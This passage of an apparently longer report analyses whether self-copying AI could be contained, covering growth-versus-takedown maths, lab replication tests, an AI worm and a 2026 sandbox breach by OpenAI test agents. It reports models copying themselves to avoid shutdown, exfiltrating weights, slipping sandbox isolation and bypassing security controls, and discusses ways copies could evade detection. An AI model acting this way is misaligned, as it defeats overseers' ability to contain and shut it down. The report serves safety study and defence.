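| 0.03 | 0.01 | +2% | doubles in about 35 days |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.5% | halves in about 140 days |

When *s* is 0.10, each copy creates a new one every ten days. If defenders remove 5% of the copies a day (*r* = 0.05), the number of copies keeps growing. If they remove 12% a day, the number shrinks, although many copies remain for a while. "Noticed and defeated" therefore means that defenders keep *r* above *s* until no copies are left, so noticing some of them is not enough.

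Hiding lowers *r* but usually lowers *s* too. A copy that moves data slowly, spends little and breaks into few machines is harder to notice, but it also takes longer to set up the next copy. In the table's third row, the copies set up new ones at less than a third of the earlier rate, but the population still grows because defenders catch only 1% of copies a day. In the last row, defenders are no better at finding copies, but the copies reproduce so slowly that the population shrinks. If an AI stays hidden by doing almost nothing, its population will shrink unless *r* is practically zero.

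Dwell times give a rough estimate of *r*. If defenders find half of the copies within 14 days, and remove each one as soon as they find it, *r* is about 0.05. Fourteen days is also the median dwell time that Mandiant reported for the break-ins it investigated in 2025. Its median for espionage, 122 days, gives an *r* of about 0.006. A population as well hidden as those spies would grow, though only barely, if each copy made another every six months or so. The true *r* could be lower, since Mandiant's figures leave out intruders nobody caught, or higher, since a large model is harder to hide than a spy's tools.

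The same model helps assess the claim that one surviving copy is enough. If defenders find copies independently and at random, a population that starts from a single copy dies out with probability *r* divided by *s*. In the first row of the table, that probability is one half, even though the population grows on average. With ten starting copies, it is less than one in a thousand. In this model, a single surviving copy is a real danger but is not certain to rebuild the population, and defenders who get down to the last few copies make it much more likely that the population dies out.

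A large sweep that leaves many copies behind achieves less. If defenders remove 90% of a population that doubles every 14 days, the population returns to its old size in under seven weeks unless they also permanently raise *r* or lower *s*. They might do this by fixing the flaw the copies use to spread, or by getting sellers of computing power to check their customers.

Real rates would not stay constant. Defenders might find many copies at once after learning to recognise one, or copies might learn from a takedown and become harder to find. *s* would fall as the population used up the cheap hardware or the easy victims. The model is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. Two laboratory tests in 2026 produced some of the first measured rates of copying.

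### Paying for the next copy

For an AI that buys its hardware, *s* depends on profit. Qu and colleagues' break-even condition is that expected income covers the total cost of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. But an agent that only breaks even has no money for a new copy, so its *s* is zero and steady takedowns will eventually eliminate it. Suppose a new copy costs $50 to set up. An agent that makes a profit of $5 a day can afford one every ten days, which is the 0.10 in the example. If it makes 50 cents a day, *s* drops to 0.01.

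There is little evidence on earnings. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker says it costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. Subtracting that from the agent's earnings would leave about $32 a week before other costs. But the two figures come from different systems, and a website can stop paying for machine-written posts at any time.

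Freelance work pays better, but in the test that Qu and colleagues cite, an agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. That test, the Remote Labor Index, is a 2025 set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to what today's best could earn. Qu and colleagues add that an agent needs only one narrow kind of paid work, and could run intermittently.

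One person who replied to Segerie argued that if AI can do a job profitably, companies will sell the same service, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of the computing power. An escaped AI would have no advantage in that market to offset its several disadvantages, such as having to hide. It would do better where lawful companies don't compete with it, which helps explain why METR's example was fraud. It could also steal its computing power and undercut everyone.

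Qu and colleagues think cryptocurrency makes it feasible for an escaped AI to handle money, because whoever holds the keys to a wallet controls what is in it and no bank has to approve the owner. Some sellers of AI services and computing power already accept such payments. Cryptocurrency helps more with spending money than with earning it. Defenders can respond by pressing those sellers to check who their customers are.

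### Who would do the removing?

The takedown rate depends on people's willingness to act as well as on their skill. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, an online discussion prompted by METR's scenario, shows how unsettled the question of responsibility was. One commenter suggested that police cybercrime units would have to be involved, and added that an AI might earn money lawfully, by freelancing or selling software, which would make it much harder to detect.

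Getting anyone to care might also be harder. A reader of Segerie's post saw only about a 60% chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs. The reader knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI existing, if it broke no other laws, and expected that many people wouldn't mind one that behaved like a small company. Shutting it down might need help from dozens of countries. The slow clean-up of Conficker makes this plausible, and a population that kept quiet could have a low *r* even after people had noticed it.

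### What has changed since 2024

Part of Ngo's reply is now out of date. He expected a large gap between the modest skills needed to rent a server and the expert hacking that worried him more. But OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, though no one had shown that an agent could support itself for long. Qu and colleagues had found only limited evidence of this in April. The break-in weakens an argument Wijk had suggested for calling a model safe, which was that it clearly lacked the security skills to avoid being shut down. It also makes METR's emphasis on earning money look dated, since a good enough hacker can take hardware without paying.

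*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate (2026)* describes laboratory tests in which models broke into computers and set up working copies of themselves. It notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability to watch for. It also cites METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, three doublings in a year would take GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes to nearly 22 hours, so the low-risk finding for that model is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

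Ngo's point about computing power has held up better. The leading companies still have far more of it than an escaped AI could expect to rent or steal, and they can use their best models to look for intruders. An escaped AI is therefore unlikely to overtake them, but it's unclear whether anyone would find every copy of it.

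## Two laboratory tests in 2026 of AI that copies itself between computers

By mid-2026, researchers could directly test some of what METR had only been able to estimate. In May, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that AI agents had broken into computers in its laboratory and set up working copies of a model on them. In June, a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that ran on a small open-weight model and worked out a separate attack for each machine it encountered. Both teams chose vulnerable computers and left them undefended, so we can learn a lot from the tests about whether an AI can copy itself, but very little about whether anybody would notice.

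### From separate skills to a complete copy

Researchers used to test the necessary skills one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four of them: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing the model on new hardware, and staying there. According to the summary in the Palisade paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families.

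An escaping AI has to get through every step in a row, so this result is further from the full ability than it sounds. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time will complete all eight only 43% of the time. On a guarded network, it might also get fewer than ten tries at each step.

In March 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves into a second container, a walled-off part of a server that behaves like a separate machine (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the best two succeeded seven times. One model that succeeded three times had only about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a decent personal computer. But the researchers had given the systems the login details for the second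 container, so the test did not show whether they could have broken in.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, treats these two studies as conflicting. It rates autonomous replication "weakly plausible" on Pan's evidence and "weakly implausible" on RepliBench's. The studies conflict less than the ratings suggest, since installing a model on a machine you have been given is much easier than finding a machine and keeping it. The review also notes that neither study showed an agent replicating over a long period while acquiring resources and evading detection.

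### Palisade's test

Palisade's researchers also required the agent to break into the target computer. Most of their runs used two containers on one server. The first held the agent and a model's weights, and the second ran a web application that the researchers had written with one fairly simple security flaw. They gave the agent one written instruction, to take control of the second container and install the model and the agent software there. No human helped after that, so the agent had to find the flaw itself.

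The researchers followed each run through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests, so moving the weights without getting the model to start was a failure. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table shows the results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model and release date | Weights it copied | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
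|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 45 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 85 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 34 of 36 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
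| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | its own | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | its own | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its 36 runs, up from 6% for Opus 4 less than a year earlier. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 in system administration rather than hacking: it was better at installing a large piece of software that is hard to set up on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, because the target was easy, but it then usually failed to move the weights across or get the model running. Palisade also describes the copying as its main contribution and leaves the measurement of hacking skill to others.

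Claude Opus 4.6 also didn't copy itself. It copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it had no access to its own weights, which stay on computers that Anthropic controls. The same is true of the GPT models. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense, and their best success rate was 33%. A model like Opus 4.6 would therefore leave a less capable model to carry out the next attack.

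Still, the 33% result is arguably more worrying. Qwen3.6-27B is a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip most AI models need. Cloud companies rent these out for a dollar or two an hour each. Anyone can download the model's weights, so no developer can seal it off.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself there and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or a little under an hour per copy, and ended only because the researchers stopped it.

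This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In the repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the second copying step worked in 9% of the runs the model didn't refuse, and the third in 6%. With one try at each step, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand times, though a real agent could try again. The distances show that a copy can travel over the ordinary internet. But the agents never had to search it for a target, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the agent could reach the next one under a name it already knew.

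### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, did make their agent look for victims. They built a small, isolated imitation of a company's network, with 33 virtual machines that stood in for servers, workstations and connected devices. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, including published software flaws and careless mistakes such as a default password.

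The researchers ran the worm 15 times, each time starting it on one machine and leaving it alone for seven days. They haven't named the model, to avoid helping imitators. They say only that it came out in 2025 and fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts and gained administrator control in 44%. Once it had control of a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time. By the end of the week, it had taken over an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and was running on 20.4 (62%). In two of the runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

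The 88% figure is partly due to help from the researchers, who gave the model purpose-built tools for installing software because it kept making mistakes at that step. Most failed attempts to get in also came from mistakes, with the model choosing a suitable approach but getting the code wrong.

#### Why many weak copies did better than one

The worm got into 70% of the machines, even though more than half its attempts failed, mainly because it could try again. When one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could start over with a different approach. If each attempt has a 44% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of getting in to 69% and a third raises it to 82%.

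The copies also shared what they found, including passwords, and avoided interfering with each other. A copy on a machine too weak to run the model could send its questions to a machine that was running it. If that machine became overloaded or disappeared, the questions went to another. An attack by a lone agent would have ended if the agent got stuck, but here the other copies continued.

Guan and colleagues go further and write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. That claim seems too strong. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable graphics processor, and the rest depended on a model running elsewhere. If defenders cut off every machine that hosted the model, the remaining copies would have no model to direct them.

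No defender removed any copies during the experiments, and in the main runs a shared pool of processors answered the copies' questions regardless of what happened on the imitation network. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm installed the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. There is therefore good evidence that the worm is resilient to failed attacks, but nobody has tested how well it would withstand takedowns.

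#### One repair no longer stops it

Fixing a single flaw can stop every copy of an ordinary worm, but the Toronto worm can look for another flaw to exploit. The researchers added three machines with flaws made public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, and let the worm read published information about them. It gained control in 41 of 67 attempts.

General precautions would still help a lot. Every machine on the test network could reach every other, and Guan and colleagues say that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because it needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target. The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady pace at first and then levelled off, rather than doubling repeatedly as people who worry about escaped AI usually imagine.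 However, a test on 33 machines is weak evidence of how such a worm would spread on the wider internet.

#### The seal around the experiment

The Toronto researchers expected the worm to control any safeguard inside a machine it was running on, so they contained it from outside, using the software that ran the virtual machines. That software blocked outgoing traffic unless a rule allowed it. When the worm requested software from the internet, it received a stored copy. On several occasions, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, and this sometimes got it past security controls on the machine it was running on.

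These precautions contained the worm, making them a small, successful example of sealing off. They barely inconvenienced the researchers because the worm needed nothing from the live internet. A company testing a more general agent might find them more inconvenient.

### The objection that somebody would see it

These results may overstate how easily AI could copy itself across real networks. Palisade's targets each had one simple flaw and kept login details where an intruder could easily reach them, which is rare in real web applications. Every machine in the Toronto test had a way in, while real networks mix vulnerable machines with many secure ones. Neither test network had intrusion-detection software or security staff to monitor it.

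The copies are also very large, with the larger Qwen model taking up about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data would use the entire capacity of a one-gigabit-per-second connection for 16 minutes, and would take more than two and a half hours on a connection a tenth as fast. Many companies watch for unusually large transfers because thieves make them. The new copy then has to run on an expensive processor that somebody else is paying for. On this view, the laboratories showed that an AI can copy itself where nobody is watching, and an AI that tried it outside a laboratory would set off alarms long before it had a copy running on another computer.

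Palisade acknowledges much of this in its paper, which lists the missing defences and suggests that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors. Few servers on the internet have such processors today.

But the researchers think detection would be harder than it sounds. Their agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to search for. Large transfers are also routine at companies that work with AI. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical organisation needed ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures Mandiant published in 2024.

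The comparison with ten days isn't very convincing. Mandiant's median covers all kinds of intrusions, including some that moved hardly any data. A program that sent out 119 gigabytes every hour would be one of the most conspicuous intruders on record, and people noticed the Morris worm, which was also conspicuous, within hours. The point about routine transfers is better. An escaped model needs machines with AI processors, and its traffic would stand out least there because the owners are used to seeing huge model files come and go.

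An escaped AI could also send its weights slowly. Sending 119 gigabytes over 30 days works out to about four gigabytes a day, which is easy to overlook. But each copy would then take a month to make another, so the number of copies would fall if defenders removed a little over 3% of them a day.

The force of the objection depends largely on which AI has escaped. It is strong for a closed model leaving its developer. The file may well be larger than a terabyte and has to come out of a few known buildings, and the developer knows exactly what to look for and can limit how fast data leaves.

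For an open-weight model it is much weaker, because the weights are already on public websites. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. The victim's records would show a download from a site that many programmers use every day. The Toronto design needs even less traffic, because only the machines that host the model need the large file. The others receive a small program that sends and receives text. Smaller models would also shrink the file, and Palisade says Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough for a consumer graphics card.

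Neither experiment can show how well an AI would hide. The Toronto researchers gave their worm no way to conceal itself because they feared building something dangerous, and they say it left regular traces that ordinary monitoring could detect. They also warn that an attacker could use the same model to work out how to avoid leaving these traces, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

### A harder network that nobody was watching

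The complaint about soft targets became much weaker on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a much better protected simulated company network, whose designers had planted no way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended test network.

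The institute's staff spent five months working on the new network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of nearly 43 hours. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

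The test therefore shows that AI agents can break into computers that researchers have not left open for them. However, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so a member of the public using the same model should not get these results. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute measured breaking in and did not report that either model tried to copy itself.

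The most important limitation for this dispute, which Thesis9 also mentions, is that no security team was watching. Zero Energy had good defenses but nobody to respond to alerts.

This test, Palisade's and Toronto's all left out defenders, so nobody can tell from them whether a well-run security team would have caught the models in the first hour or missed them altogether. If defenders took Mandiant's typical 14 days to notice a break-in, a model that needs 15 hours would finish nearly two weeks earlier, but that figure may not apply here because the models had no defenders to avoid and may have made a great deal of noise.

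### Able to copy and inclined to copy

In every successful case described so far, people had directed the AI to copy itself. Palisade explicitly instructed its agents to do so, and the Toronto researchers built their agent to spread. An AI that can copy itself may never do so unprompted, so these results don't show that a model would try to escape.

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that had been able to copy itself, would do so without being told to. They gave it a notice about a system upgrade that would permanently shut down the old version, meaning the model itself. They told it to analyse the notice and try to keep the system and its ongoing processes running during the upgrade, but did not mention copying. The model reasoned that the shutdown would interrupt those processes, and it set up a complete copy of itself on another server.

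The researchers describe this as self-replication without explicit instructions, which is accurate but generous, because they had told the model to keep the system running and making a copy is a sensible way to do that. The notice listed "self-replication risk" as the reason for the upgrade, which may have suggested copying to the model. The researchers report only one trial. In another experiment, the model found a way to restart itself after they shut it down, but they had directly asked it to prevent a shutdown.

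The upgrade experiment shows that a model may copy itself as a means to some other goal, without anything like a wish to survive. An operator could easily cause this by accident, for example by asking an agent to keep a service running no matter what, without thinking about what the agent will do when somebody tries to switch the service off.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a larger test of the same kind. Its agents managed services on a group of computers, and more than half of the models tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. Human engineers also add copies when a service is overloaded, so the concern is how many copies some models made and how much computing power they used. At least one model stopped copying entirely when the instructions forbade the agents to use more computing power. Models that reasoned step by step before acting were less prone to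 runaway copying.

Palisade cites two other findings. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though success on its measures of the ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. These results suggest that models rarely copy themselves without a reason, but can do so often in some circumstances. Nobody has a full list of those circumstances, and the models in these studies are older than the ones that broke into Zero Energy.

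An AI's own inclination to spread matters much less if a person wants it to spread. The model might refuse, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 77 of its first 124 runs. Its copies refused to attack a third machine in 327 of 421 runs. But these refusals depended heavily on how the researchers had worded the request, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

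## Anthropic's 2026 study of AI running on cheap household devices

Palisade's copies and the Toronto worm all needed a graphics processor somewhere, and the owners of those processors tend to watch how they are used. If copies could run on household gadgets instead, no cloud company or chip owner could notice them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work on the Anthropic team that looks for risky behaviour in AI, tested how close this is in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They think small models may be months away from being able to spread across everyday internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes.

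Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each covering part of the process.

### A model on 15 TV boxes

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They wanted to run a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion weights, but each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory. So they put a piece of the model on each box (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

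At that speed, a 100-word reply takes between five and six minutes. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target, and 300 short replies would take the boxes more than a day. That fits the researchers' own estimate of a day or more per copy, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

Splitting a model up also makes it fragile. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available at once less than half the time. A worm could keep spare copies of each piece, but then it would need more boxes.

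This experiment shows that very cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, though slowly. The researchers owned the boxes and set up the model themselves, so they did not test whether an AI could break into such devices or spread between them.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

Household devices differ in their chips, memory and software, and an ordinary worm runs only on the kinds its author prepared for. Zhou and Freeman therefore tested whether a model could work out on its own how to run a trained model on different hardware. A model with 9 billion weights succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Claude Opus 4, a far more powerful model from 2025, failed at the installation step in Palisade's tests, though the two tasks were not the same.

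Small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, first-generation copies succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. The chance of three copies in a row succeeding is about 9% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one.

The notes are relevant to Segerie and others' argument about evolution because they let otherwise identical copies differ. Notes can change from one generation to the next while the weights stay the same, and a copy that inherits good notes has an advantage. However, the improvement covered only the set-up task, and the best result was 84%.

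### Eight imitation devices

To test the whole process, the researchers used eight cloud machines running software that imitates Android devices, behind a firewall. They planted a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the process. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. Zhou and Freeman say models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete it.

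With only five trials, GLM-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving each machine with an entry point that required no login, so they treat the result as an upper bound on the success rate outside the laboratory.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a further limitation. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the copying from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

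No single test showed a small model breaking into real household devices, running on them and spreading from there. People installed the model on the TV boxes, which were real devices, while the worm spread among imitation devices under the direction of a large model running elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman concede, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

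### "Engineered to succeed"

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought the headline was wrong. He pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines were open to anyone. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still fell short of the headline claim. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register.

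Some of Kurtzer's objections are stronger than others. The AI was told to spread, as in Palisade's test, so the study doesn't show whether an AI would do this unprompted, but the instruction matters little for whether one could. His point about the testing software would be serious if that software had to start the programs on every new machine, because starting the copy is the last step of replication. It would be less serious if the software started only the first program, since someone has to start the first copy of any worm.

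The experiment did not include breaking into devices, which is the largest gap between it and the claim. For this kind of device, though, breaking in may not be much of an obstacle. According to Stanciuc, a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems", which is true of breaking into TV boxes. But that makes the study more worrying, because a worm would not need brilliant hacking skills to get into devices like these.

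Zhou and Freeman had already stated the main limits that critics complained about, including the open port and the separate server. The remaining dispute is whether "months away" is a fair summary of experiments with such limits. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do, which seems the better reading. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the tests, since it sells access to closed models and competes with the free ones it is warning about.

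### The forecast for the end of 2026

The researchers measured how quickly small open-weight models had been improving and extended the trend. If the trend continues, a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, by what they call a rough estimate. At the beginning of December, that deadline was still a few weeks away. The most direct way to check the estimate would be to run the same eight-machine test on the newest small models.

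Even if the forecast comes true on time, a small model that passes the simplified test would not yet be a working replicator. It would also have to work at the speed of the hardware it had taken over and cope with devices that nobody had left open. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

Saxton, who writes about AI security, ran a small test at home that illustrates how hard it is to get both speed and competence from cheap hardware. He put a Gemma model with one billion weights on the small computer that controls some of his lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over thirty times faster than Anthropic's 15 boxes. He gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others. When he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model, which wasn't connected to anything,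 issued a command to switch the light on. Saxton thought a version with four billion weights would probably have done better, but it needed more memory than the computer had to spare.

### What a doubling time of days demands of defenders

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubles every three days, one infected device becomes about 650 after four weeks and two million, the size of Kimwolf, after nine.

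In the simple model used earlier for METR's scenario, that population shrinks only if defenders keep finding and cleaning half of all infected devices within three days of infection. Mandiant's median time for noticing an intruder is 14 days, and that figure comes from organisations that can afford to hire Mandiant. At that pace, the population would still double about every four days.

The slow start gives defenders some time. If they know about the few hundred devices infected in the first month, they can manage that number.

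The copies would also have very little computing power between them, so an AI could plausibly survive on household devices but would find it hard to become powerful there. According to Stanciuc, the researchers estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf would have about the computing power of 40 of Nvidia's high-end H100 chips. Renting that many costs perhaps one or two thousand dollars a day, which anybody with money would find far easier than hijacking two million televisions. Forty chips is also only a quarter of the hardware Wijk assumed for a single cluster in 2024.

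*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, allows that some systems able to copy themselves and resist shutdown might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. They could still be a nuisance, since hijacked household devices can knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, even without AI.

The study also doesn't show that the most advanced models could hide on household devices. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, such a model would fill the memory of more than 600 of the study's TV boxes, and it would run far too slowly to be useful.

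### Who is watching a television box?

A company's server has an administrator and a budget, so somebody may ask why it is so busy, whereas the owner of a TV box just wants to watch television. The Morris worm was noticed because it slowed machines until they were useless, but Saxton's computer kept controlling his house normally while it ran the model. It warmed from 54 to 68 degrees, which few people would notice in a cupboard. This was one evening's test with a very small model, and a larger one that used all of a box's memory might well make the picture stutter. The owner would probably restart the box or assume the broadband was at fault.

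*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), by contrast, argues that the covert spread of current large models would be easy to detect because they need so much computing power and storage, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is convincing for a model that needs a data centre, but when a small model runs on household devices, the internet provider is the only outsider well placed to notice.

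According to Stanciuc, Zhou and Freeman point out that a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and that providers could look for these transfers and quarantine the affected customers. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, which is more than most TV boxes ever upload. Sending it from a home with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second would take half an hour.

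Downloading the weights would look much more ordinary, since streaming films for an evening uses a similar amount of data. A worm could have each new device fetch them from a public website, a possibility the researchers raise in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). But this would give defenders a central point at which to stop it, because the website's operators could notice thousands of household devices requesting the same file and block them, at least until the worm found another source.

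### How long hijacked home devices stay hijacked

Two earlier botnets give some idea of what happens after defenders discover that home devices have been hijacked. Mirai appeared in August 2016 and took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Its creators used it to flood websites with traffic. Within two months one of them had published the code, and others released new versions for years.

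Individual devices recovered faster than that history suggests. Michel van Eeten, who had helped measure Conficker's slow decline, later worked on a trial, published in 2019, with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. When the provider cut customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone made no measurable difference. But between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even when customers weren't notified, probably in large part because Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so a restart erased it.

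Quarantine on that scale would remove infections about as fast as the worm that Zhou and Freeman describe could spread. If infections disappear at a steady rate and 92% are gone after 14 days, half are gone in a little under four days. That would shrink a population that doubles every five days, but one that doubles every three would keep growing. The 14 days also started only once the provider knew which customers to contact, and many providers never quarantine anyone.

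BADBOX 2.0 was much harder to remove. It consisted mostly of cheap Android devices, including TV boxes, and many had the malicious software installed before anyone bought them. Restarting such a device does not remove the software, and the practical remedy is to throw the device away. The security firm HUMAN reported more than a million infected devices in March 2025. When Google sued the people behind the botnet in July, it put the number at more than ten million. Some of that increase probably reflects better counting, but the devices were clearly not cleaned up quickly. An earlier version of the scheme had been public since October 2023, so infected boxes were still on sale well over a year after the first warning.

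An AI on a TV box could resemble either botnet. If a restart erased it, as with Mirai, it would depend on nearby copies to reinfect the device, and a good provider could probably reduce the number of copies over time. If it could save its weights and restart with the box, it might last as long as the box did. Anthropic's experiments don't show which is more likely, because the researchers never tried to remove the worm.

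## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, after getting past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. Unlike the laboratory tests, this case involved defenders, at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the agents and shut them out. OpenAI realised a week later that the agents were its own, 55 days after agents in its research environment first got online without permission.

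### A sandbox with one way out

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task describes a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data, which proves that it got in. The two models that took part in the breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work with other agents.

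OpenAI wanted to find the limits of what the models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on the sandbox instead. In its first statement about the breach, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could use an internal service that fetched software packages from public registries. That service was connected to the internet, so the agents were only one step away from it. The agents also shared the service, although their sandboxes were supposed to keep them apart.

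### Six weeks of warnings

The trouble started in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company accidentally gave an agent a task that required online files it couldn't reach. The agent left a file on the package service while trying, unsuccessfully, to get online through it. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned.

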